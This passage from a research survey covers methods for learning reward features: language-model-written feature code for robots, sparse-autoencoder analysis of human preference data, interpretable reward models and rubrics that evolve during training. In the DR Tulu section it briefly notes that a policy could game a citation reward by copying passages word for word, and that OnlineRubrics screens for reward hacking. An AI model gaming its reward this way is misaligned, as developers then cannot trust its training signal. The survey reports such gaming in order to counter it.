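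The most successful network received a list of facts about each object, such as its distance from the gripper, its type and whether it was fragile, hot or open. Engineers had to specify these facts by hand, which brought back some of the earlier dependence on supplied components. With these facts, the new networks could represent a rule that applies only to open cups. FERL's network had no input for whether a cup was open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups.

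Moving an object can still be ambiguous, because it also changes that object's distance from everything else on the table. If someone moves the laptop away from the cup, they could be worried about the robot's path or about the cup. Ngui and colleagues have not yet tested how people choose between moving the robot and moving the scene.

### Features that a language model writes

The teacher knows what a feature taught through traces is supposed to mean, but its definition is in the weights of a network. People can plot the network's output, but they can't read the rule behind it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, made the definition readable by having a language model write it as code. Their method, ALGAE, starts with a few demonstrations and an incomplete set of features, and then repeats four steps:

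1. The robot uses the demonstrations to learn weights for its current features, then plans its best path.
2. The language model GPT-4o receives the robot's path, the person's path, a description of the task and scene, and the list of known features. It proposes one new feature to explain why the person's path is better.
3. GPT-4o writes code that computes this feature, and the robot adds it to its vocabulary.
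4. The robot learns all the weights again and plans a new path. If this is close enough to the demonstration, the process stops.

The person only has to demonstrate the task. They don't need to know which feature is missing or how to teach it.

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on simulated tasks in which the robot lacked one relevant feature. Scores ran from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. On simple grids, such as one where the robot had to avoid lava, ALGAE scored at least 0.99. The table shows its scores on a task in which a simulated arm carried coffee to a new location.

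| Method | Avoid laptop | Stay near table | Keep cup upright | Avoid person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Language model lists features; robot learns weights | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Language model chooses features and weights | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Learning from raw positions | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Random path | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

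Learning from raw positions was about as good as picking a path at random. Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE beat the alternatives on every feature, but in their figures it did no better at avoiding the person than a language model that chose both features and weights. With three runs per method, small differences mean little. ALGAE's advantage on the laptop task is much larger.

Methods that asked for all the features at once tended to produce many irrelevant ones, whereas comparing two paths gives the language model evidence about what this person cares about. ALGAE's lead grew in tests with Spot, a legged robot with an arm, in a cluttered room. In one task, throwing away a wet rag without dripping on a textbook, the language model on its own added the robot's position relative to every object in the scene.

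In the simulated tests, ALGAE decided when to stop by comparing the robot's path with the demonstration on the complete set of true features, including any that the robot still lacked. A real robot could not do this, because nobody has written down the complete set for a real home. Comparing the paths on the known features alone could end the process too early. For instance, if the only known feature is distance from the goal, two paths that both reach the goal would look similar, even if one passes over a laptop. Comparing every raw coordinate could make the process continue too long, because the language model would propose unnecessary features to explain harmless differences in movement.

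Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that ideally a person would judge whether the robot is behaving as they want. That would be more realistic, but it would require some of the human effort that ALGAE was meant to save. They did not test how the method performs when people make that judgment.

### Broadening and removing features

If a method can only add features, a person's many corrections fill its vocabulary with features that are too narrow or no longer relevant. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which takes corrections in words and can also broaden or remove features. Suppose a robot knows its distance from the goal and from a fridge, and someone tells it, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." FLEX should add the distance from the stove, broaden it to cover all heat sources, and drop the fridge.

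The researchers built small navigation tasks that needed different combinations of these edits. All methods used GPT-4o, and the scores again ran from 0 to 1.

| Method | Add only | Broaden only | Remove only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ALGAE (only adds) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Long list, then removal | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One prompt for the whole update | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

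A method without one of these edits was bound to struggle on tasks designed to need it. The last row is a fairer test, because a single prompt could in principle have made any edit. Its uneven scores suggest that splitting the job into explicit steps helps.

In 105 trials of the individual edits, the language model made mistakes in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of broadening steps and 3.8% of removals. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one mistake. Not every mistake would change the robot's behaviour, and a person could fix some with later corrections. In simulated sequences of five corrections, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two and kept scoring well, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

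Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm using FLEX, ALGAE and the method that starts from a long list. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performance, understanding of their intent and avoiding unintended consequences, but did not find it significantly easier to use. The researchers gave each participant a preference to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed them the ideal path, so the study did not test whether FLEX can learn people's own, possibly unusual, preferences. The researchers expect those to be difficult because FLEX relies on the language model's common sense. An owner who wants the robot to avoid the laptop but not an old phone might have to correct the robot again after FLEX broadens "laptop" to "electronics".

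Some flaws are much easier to find in a written definition of a feature than in a network trained on traces. The sample code that FLEX gives the language model measures how far the arm comes within 40 centimetres of each matching object, then averages over those objects. If the language model follows this pattern for electronics, the penalty for hovering over a laptop will halve when someone puts a phone at the other end of the table, unless the weight changes too. Anyone who reads the code can see this and replace the average with a sum.

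FLEX uses words only to select the relevant features, and learns their weights from demonstrations. If someone says, "Stay even further away from the laptop," FLEX doesn't use "even further" to strengthen the preference. FLEX might also remove a feature the person still cares about if the language model labels it irrelevant to the current correction. FLEX includes earlier corrections in its prompts, which should reduce this risk.

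### Asking about features the robot already has

Sometimes a robot has the right feature but too little evidence about its weight. A person concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances, even though they care about the laptop too. The robot could easily conclude that the laptop doesn't matter. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot look for features whose values vary widely between demonstrations. It compares this variation with what it would expect if the person were paying attention to each feature and if they weren't. It then names any doubtful features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

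A study with 12 people and a real robot arm tested the effect of naming a feature. After hearing which feature the robot was unsure about, people gave demonstrations that raised its score by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when people first watched it perform the task. The differences are statistically significant but small. The robot always named the right feature, so the study measured the benefit of a correct question but not how often a robot would ask one.

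This approach adds nothing to the vocabulary. Merker and colleagues start from a list of candidate features, as does *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses the same kind of detection and studies how a robot should resolve the uncertainty. A long list makes detection harder because Merker and colleagues consider every possible set of neglected features, and there are 16 sets with four features and more than a million with twenty. They therefore had a language model discard irrelevant features first, but this could also discard an unusual concern before the robot could ask about it.

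## Finding new features in human preference data

A robot that asks about neglected features can only ask about the ones on its list. Developers of language models can also search for unlisted features in the hundreds of thousands of choices that people have already made between pairs of responses. If people consistently favoured some property, those choices should show a pattern even if nobody has named the property. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents WIMHF, a method that looks for such patterns in three steps.

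### From pairs of responses to named features

The first step finds ways in which responses differ. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and Movva and colleagues subtract one response's list from the other's. The difference, $e$, contains information about how the two responses differ, but its individual numbers have no clear meaning. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a dense list of numbers as a few active features:

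$$z = \text{KeepLargest}(W_{\text{enc}}\, e + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ holds the values of the 32 features in the autoencoder's dictionary. For each pair, the network sets all but about four of these values to zero and reconstructs $e$ from the rest. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|e - \hat e\|^2$. Because so few features are active per pair, this error is lowest when each feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs. The sign of a value shows which response has more of the feature. For example, if a feature tracks emojis, a positive value means that response A uses more of them than response B.

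The second step puts the features into words. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what sets the responses apart. A smaller model, given only the description, then marks which response fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. Movva and colleagues generate five descriptions per feature, keep the one with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass, compared with only 4.9 of 32 when the features come from principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data.

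This test is lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity was only 0.33. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because the marks take only three values, but many descriptions probably leave out much of what activates the feature. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading examples with a range of feature values.

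The third step estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell)$$

The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the one in the Bradley–Terry model, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. If $\beta_j$ is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature raises a 50% chance of winning to about 60%. Long responses tend to have more headings and lists, so without the length term, the regression could attribute an effect of length to formatting.

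The regression tests each feature separately, so two features that often occur together can each get credit for the same effect. To check for this, Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features for each of five datasets into a joint regression, and 47 of the 50 remained significant. They also caution that a feature can predict choices without causing them.

### What the responses allow people to express

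The first two steps don't use the labels. They find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the properties on which the responses in a dataset differ. The third step finds expressed preferences, the subset of these properties that predict which response people chose.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the measurable preferences depend on where the responses come from. Contributors to both datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values with a language model. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's came from one model, which was asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or the environment. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) applied the same kind of sparse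 autoencoder to both datasets to characterise the pairs that reward models memorise. Its features distinguished groups of pairs clearly in PRISM but much less clearly in Community Alignment, probably because one model's responses differ more subtly.

Developers can therefore check a dataset before paying anyone to label it. If no feature concerns privacy, they can first generate responses that differ on privacy. The check can miss rare differences because the dictionary has only 32 features.

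### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues compared the features with a black-box reward model, a 3-billion-parameter language model that they trained on the same choices. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well a model's predictions separate pairs that A won from pairs that B won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The middle column gives the AUC of a simple regression on all 1,536 embedding numbers.

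| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Black-box reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

On average, the features achieve about two-thirds of the black box's improvement over guessing. The share is 93% on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

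The middle column shows that roughly two-thirds of the average gap exists before the sparse autoencoder compresses the embeddings, so extracting more features from the same embeddings is unlikely to close it. The embeddings cover only the responses, so the features cannot depend on what the user asked. The embeddings are also unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would work on mathematics or code.

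Some of the people who labelled Community Alignment wrote why they preferred a response, which provides another check on the features. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features. For example, one person wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, and the matching feature was about itemised lists. With four randomly chosen inactive features instead, the figure was 33.3%, so a good part of the 60.4% could come from broad descriptions or from the language model accepting loose matches.

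Movva and colleagues also asked three outside machine-learning researchers to rate the 47 significant features. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The raters judged whether each description was clear, not whether it fitted the feature.

### Preferences that should not become rewards

The strongest preference that WIMHF found on LMArena was against refusals. Responses that refused the user's request had a win rate 31 percentage points lower, after controlling for length. The pairs with the highest values for this feature typically contained a correct refusal of a toxic request and a response with unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Three of the five strongest features on LMArena were potentially unsafe. A developer who rewarded every discovered preference would train a policy to comply with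 harmful requests.

Movva and colleagues instead used the feature to correct the data. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the largest feature values, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The model no longer systematically favoured unsafe responses, and its accuracy on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

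The method found the pattern, but people had to decide that the voters were wrong. That decision shouldn't apply to every refusal, because users can have good reasons to dislike one, such as when the request was harmless. Replacing the voters with a language model would introduce different preferences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, which also used sparse autoencoders, compared three language models with human annotators and found that the models favoured refusals of sensitive requests more often than people did.

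Other discovered preferences hold only in some contexts. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that people objected to mentions of sustainability that were irrelevant to the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. A reward model with a fixed penalty for mentioning sustainability would also penalise a good answer to a question about recycling.

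An average preference can also hide disagreement. Most people in Community Alignment preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. For those people, a single weight learned from everyone's choices would have the wrong sign.

### Putting a dictionary inside the reward model

WIMHF explains the data, but a reward model trained on it can still be a black box. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built interpretable features into the reward model itself. To make their model, SARM, they first trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of a Llama 3 language model, halfway through its layers. They used only the state at the end of each sentence, which should reflect the meaning of the whole sentence better than the state at an arbitrary word.

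Zhang and colleagues then remove all the later layers and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the features. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has a dictionary of 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for each response. They freeze the sparse autoencoder and train the weights and the earlier layers on 80,000 ordinary preference pairs, so nobody has to label individual features. After training, GPT-4o describes each feature based on the texts that activate it.

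This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model with nearly twice as many parameters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained dictionary with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the improvement did not come from extra parameters alone. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2.

The accuracy is better established than the feature names. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but the texts that activated it included a standard closing line inviting further questions. Another feature, labelled "derogatory and offensive", was active on a mild joke about people of different nationalities in a bar. The names may also become outdated, because the layers that feed into the frozen sparse autoencoder change during training. A developer who trains the model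 further would have to check the names again.

*SparseRM* describes a design that needs less training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) take a ready-made dictionary and choose 128 features that are active much more often on preferred responses than on rejected ones, and 128 for which the reverse is true. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the language model's internal state, and a small network scores a response by how strongly the model's state points in each of these 256 directions. Only this network needs training, and about 1,000 preference pairs are enough. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that the network ranked correctly with different inputs.

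| Input to the small network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Whole internal state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions did almost as well as the selected ones, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected directions correspond to meaningful features. SparseRM is also harder to interpret than SARM, because all 256 values contribute to every score and the small network can combine them in complicated ways. When the reward models filtered training data for a policy, the selected directions did better than the whole internal state by only 0.3 to 1.2 points.

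### Choosing which concept labels to buy

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) criticises such designs for learning features separately from the reward, since those features may not be relevant to people's preferences. It also points out that these designs typically use the same weights for every prompt, which is a problem in cases like the sustainability example.

A concept bottleneck avoids both problems by starting from concepts that people have chosen. The model must first predict a value for each concept, then compute the score from those values. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model of this kind, CB-RM, with ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity, safety and readability. A language model encodes the prompt and response, and two small networks do the rest. One predicts the concept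 values $f(x,y)$ along with how uncertain each is. The other reads only the prompt and sets the weights $g(x)$:

$$r(x,y) = g(x)^{\top} f(x,y)$$

Safety can therefore count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem.

The disadvantage is the cost of labels. For each pair, someone has to say which response is better on each concept. The dataset that Laguna and colleagues used has about 64,000 prompts, so labelling one pair per prompt on all ten concepts would take 640,000 judgements. CB-RM instead buys 320 labels per round, choosing those with the highest expected information gain:

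$$\text{gain} = H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(s \mid \theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(s \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the unknown label, $\theta$ stands for different versions of the model that fit the data so far, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The gain is large when each version makes a confident prediction but their predictions differ. Suppose half of them give a 95% chance that response A is safer and the other half give 5%. Their average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The label therefore provides 0.71 bits of information about which versions are wrong. If every version gives 50%, the average is again 50%, but the gain is zero because the label would not help to choose between them.

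Choosing labels this way improved the accuracy of the concept predictions faster than choosing labels at random. Choosing the labels with the highest predicted variance made little difference. But all the methods predicted the overall preference with about the same accuracy.

The experiment was also easier than a real one because GPT-4o supplied the concept labels and Laguna and colleagues computed the overall preferences as a weighted sum of those labels. The ten concepts therefore fully determined the preferences, so the experiment cannot show how much of a real person's preference they would miss. GPT-4o also judged all ten concepts in one prompt, so buying labels individually would save more money with human annotators than it would have here.

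Laguna and colleagues also warn about leakage, where a concept's predicted value carries information unrelated to its name. A "readability" score that also tracked correctness would help predict preferences, but anyone who adjusted its weight would also unintentionally change how much correctness counts.

### What one more feature requires

These researchers all trained their models with a fixed set of features, but adding a concern such as privacy would take more work with some designs than with others.

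| Design | Labels used | Work needed for one more feature |
|---|---|---|
| WIMHF | Existing preference labels | Have a language model label pairs for it, or retrain the dictionary |
| SARM | 80,000 preference pairs | Change its weight if it is in the dictionary; otherwise retrain the dictionary and then the reward model |
| SparseRM | About 1,000 preference pairs per task | Select another direction and retrain the small network |
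| CB-RM | Preference labels and 320 concept labels per round | Collect labels for it, add an output to both networks, and retrain |

The work needed to use a new feature in SARM depends on whether its dictionary already contains that feature. Zhang and colleagues tested the easy case, where it does, using safety as the example. They found the most relevant feature from labelled safety examples and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for safe responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores barely changed. With 65,536 features, the dictionary probably has some counterpart for many concerns, but finding it still takes labelled examples.

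CB-RM always needs new labels, though it gives the developer more control over what the feature means. Expected information gain could help choose which pairs to label, but the selection would probably be poor at first because the model would not yet have learned anything about the new concept.

Another option is to attach a dictionary to an existing reward model. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) calculates how much each feature raises or lowers the reward, although the features leave part of the variation in reward unexplained. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses formatting features while the reward model scores a response, without retraining the model. These tools can expose or weaken what the reward model already responds to, but they cannot make it respond to a concern it never learned.

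WIMHF has a simpler option, which is to use a feature's description in place of the feature itself. To compare preferences across datasets, Movva and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of features from one dataset and had it label 10,000 pairs in each of the others. A developer could add "protects people's privacy" in the same way, without changing the dictionary. The new feature's values would depend on how well the language model applies the description.

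### Whether the same features come back

Retraining a dictionary can change its existing features, because training starts from random values and different starting values can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their starting values. When the two dictionaries had about 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one had a close match in the other. Smaller dictionaries overlapped more. Many of the unmatched features had clear descriptions, so a single training run can easily miss a feature that people would understand and want.

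*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results from 96 sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and only 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues matched features more loosely. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them did little damage. They also tended to cover the same region of the model's internal states in every run, which suggests that each run divides up that region differently. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable.

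A feature may not be reproducible even if its dictionary reconstructs the model's states accurately or its description is convincing. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one common type, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's states almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on an untrained language model with random weights. Hardly any features reappeared between runs, yet some of their descriptions scored well on automatic tests.

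WIMHF's small dictionaries may be more stable. Movva and colleagues trained two of them on HH-RLHF with different starting values and report that most features had a very similar counterpart in the other dictionary. But they compared descriptions, and similar descriptions can cover different cases. One run had a feature for withholding guidance on "committing wrongdoing", and its counterpart was about refusing advice on "committing violence or murder". If a developer transferred the first feature's weight to the second, a response that refused to help with tax fraud might no longer get credit.

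A feature can also be reproducible but fail to activate when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model read texts that activated a feature and write ten similar ones, then measured how many of the new texts activated it. Of 1,347 features with very good descriptions, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures, since people rated 79% of those that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it.

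That failure rate of about 6% probably understates the problem. Before testing, Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rare or that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed most of the dictionary. They also found that larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average. One known cause is that a specific feature can displace a general one, so that a feature for mathematics stays inactive on a text about algebra. In a reward model, a penalty for harmful advice could similarly fail on a particular kind of harmful advice. Reading the examples that activate the feature would not reveal this, so a developer also needs to test it on new examples that should activate it.

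## Adding written criteria while a language model trains

A feature written as a sentence needs no dictionary, so a grader can apply a new criterion as soon as it is written. A rubric can therefore grow during training in response to unforeseen behaviour. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that extend rubrics this way, all of which use a language model rather than a person to write the new criteria.

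### How the loop works

The systems differ in detail, but most repeat these steps for each training prompt:

1. The policy writes several responses.
2. A language model compares them and looks for differences that the rubric misses.
3. It turns those differences into criteria with weights.
4. The system merges or discards duplicates.
5. The grader scores the responses with the new criteria included.
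6. The training algorithm updates the policy.

For the last step, they all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with the others written for the same prompt. If the responses earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of response $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A common cause is saturation, where every response meets a criterion.

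In the limewater example from Rezaei and colleagues, the focused response and the one that digresses into solubility both score 9/9. Suppose a language model compares them and adds the criterion "leaves out chemistry that the test does not need", with a weight of 3. The focused response now scores 12/12 = 1 and the digressive one 9/12 = 0.75. If these are the only two responses, their advantages are +1 and −1.

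The normalized rewards would still be +1 and −1 if the weight were 1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the responses, so a criterion that alone separates them determines the whole update for that prompt, however small its weight. A bad criterion therefore has the most influence on prompts where the old criteria no longer separate the responses, which are the prompts that most need new criteria.

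The same comparison could also produce a criterion that rewards the false claim that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, because the basic loop does not check the chemistry.

### OnlineRubrics

Rezaei and colleagues motivated OnlineRubrics with their bound on the gradient error. The method compares eight pairs of responses per prompt. In each pair, one response comes from the current policy and the other from a control policy, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step.

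OpenAI's o3-mini is the extractor, the model that writes the criteria. Its prompt includes the existing rubric and an instruction to look for signs of reward hacking. Every criterion must describe something in one of the two responses, and the extractor can return an empty list. It can assign only positive weights, so it has to phrase a fault as something to avoid. After a second prompt merges overlapping criteria, about eight new ones remain. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the responses on the human-written and new criteria together.

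The published algorithm starts with an empty list of new criteria each time a prompt comes up. The human-written criteria stay, but each new criterion affects only one update unless the extractor produces it again.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for three passes over 1,500 everyday prompts, and separately over 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics. The table shows some of their results. The first column of scores rates answers to prompts the policy had not seen, using only human-written criteria. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are benchmarks in which a language model chooses between two answers. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and its scores come from the expert training runs.

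| Training reward | Human-written criteria | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, control is starting model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
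| OnlineRubrics, control is previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

OnlineRubrics' headline gain over fixed human rubrics is about 8 points on AlpacaEval without the length adjustment, and 2.4 to 3.5 points with it. The adjustment matters because training on the fixed rubrics raised the unadjusted win rate by 16 points while the adjusted rate fell slightly. On GPQA, OnlineRubrics gained less than 2 points.

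The small rise on human-written criteria, from 61.0 to at most 63.2, is more informative about the new criteria than the AlpacaEval result. The policy trained partly on criteria from a language model and got better at meeting criteria that people had written for other prompts. The new criteria must therefore have overlapped with what people wanted, at least as GPT-4.1-mini graded it.

The choice of control policy for the second response made little difference. Policies one step apart are nearly identical, so the extractor probably relied more on chance variation between responses than on long-term changes in the policy. Criteria drawn from single responses did worse on most tests, but the extractor for that comparison received only responses from the starting model, so it also could not detect habits that emerged during training.

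Rezaei and colleagues had a language model compare the original rubrics with those from the last pass and sort the changes into themes. The most common theme was reproducibility and transparency, followed by practicality (8.3%), resistance to gaming (7.7%), iterative planning (7.4%) and clear organisation (6.6%). Many of these qualities could apply to almost any prompt.

A chemistry prompt about an economical way to make a compound from glyoxal shows both the value and the weakness of the method. The extractor added a criterion against switching languages partway through, which a chemist writing a rubric would be unlikely to think of. It also added a criterion for using glyoxal as the starting material, which the human rubric already had, so that property counted twice.

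### Checking criteria against sources

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) gave the model that writes the criteria outside information. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do deep research, which involves searching for sources and writing a long answer with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads the results of a web search on each question and writes an initial rubric, which applies throughout training. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the responses of the policy being trained and the sources the policy found, and proposes more criteria.

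Some of the added criteria are positive and reward useful information that the policy has discovered, while others are negative and subtract points for bad habits. For example, the policy earns a separate reward for citations that support its claims. It could raise that reward by copying passages word for word, so a negative criterion can penalise the copying.

Shao and colleagues tested the value of searching by training a model for 500 steps with three kinds of fixed rubric. The model's average score across four benchmarks started at 54.7. It rose to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics written without a search, and 56.7 with rubrics written after a search. Adding criteria during training raised the average by up to another 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued.

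The final model averaged 65.6, compared with 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Most of that gain probably came from training on rubrics of any kind, since the evolving criteria accounted for only about 2 points when tested. The method did not depend on GPT-4.1. After 1,000 steps, the average was 59.6 when GPT models wrote and graded the criteria, and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, did both.

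### Training the model that writes the criteria

GPT-4.1 and o3-mini receive no feedback on the quality of their criteria. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to write criteria as well as responses. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses and four candidate sets of criteria. For one training question about storing insulin, the original rubric said that opened insulin generally lasts up to 28 days at room temperature, depending on the type. One response mentioned that insulin degludec can last 56 days, and the policy wrote a criterion that rewards giving the duration for each type.

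A frozen copy of the original model checks each criterion for six kinds of error, including factual conflicts, duplication and requirements that nobody could verify. The policy then earns a reward based on three measurements:

- the share of its criteria that pass the check
- the share that separate the eight responses
- the correlation between the scores from one set of criteria and the average scores from the other sets

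The last measurement favours criteria that rank responses the same way as the others. But all four sets come from the same model, so they could agree because they share a mistake. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not establish correctness.

The table compares EvoRubric with fixed rubrics and with a version in which a separate, untrained model of the same size kept adding criteria. It shows averages over five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science.

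| Source of criteria | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, written by the starting model | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Added by an untrained model | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| Added by the policy itself (EvoRubric) | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Adding criteria barely helped until the model learned to write better ones. In the medical experiments, replacing the untrained 8B writer with the more capable GPT-4.1 also raised the score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, from 39.5 to 42.3. EvoRubric scored 45.1.

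*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a different system with almost the same name, keeps the rubric writer and the policy in separate adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights attached to one shared model. It rewards the rubric writer for separating responses, covering varied topics and staying close to an expert-written rubric. The policy also revises its answers using the new rubric, and the writer gets a higher reward if the revisions score higher on the expert rubric.

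With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model earned 36.6% of the available points on hard HealthBench questions, versus 27.8% when trained on the fixed expert rubrics. A version that never used the expert rubrics reached 34.0%. But on a second medical benchmark, that version fell to 41.7%, from 56.0% before training, while the version with expert rubrics rose to 60.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results suggest that criteria can drift towards the training questions when nothing ties them to human-written ones. Ding and colleagues also warn that a policy and a rubric writer built on the same model may amplify each other's biases.

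### Criteria that become more specific

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, describe RACE, in which one model alternates between answering prompts and learning to write rubrics. It switches to rubric writing when too many groups of responses all score highly. For practice, it uses prompts on which the responses differed but their scores barely did. The system saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each such prompt, together with $m_{\text{old}}$, the difference between their scores. A new rubric that gives a difference of $m_{\text{new}}$ then earns

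$$S = \text{clip}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\, 0.05)},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

where "clip" limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the old rubric put response A ahead of B by 0.10. A new rubric that puts A ahead by 0.06 earns 0.6, and one that puts A ahead by 0.10 or more earns 1. If a new rubric puts B ahead by 0.10, it earns −1, even if B really is better. The writer therefore learns to preserve the old rubric's rankings, including any mistakes.

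RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for a similar system that switched at preset times. Chen and colleagues also examined the rubrics written for the same 100 prompts at different stages of training.

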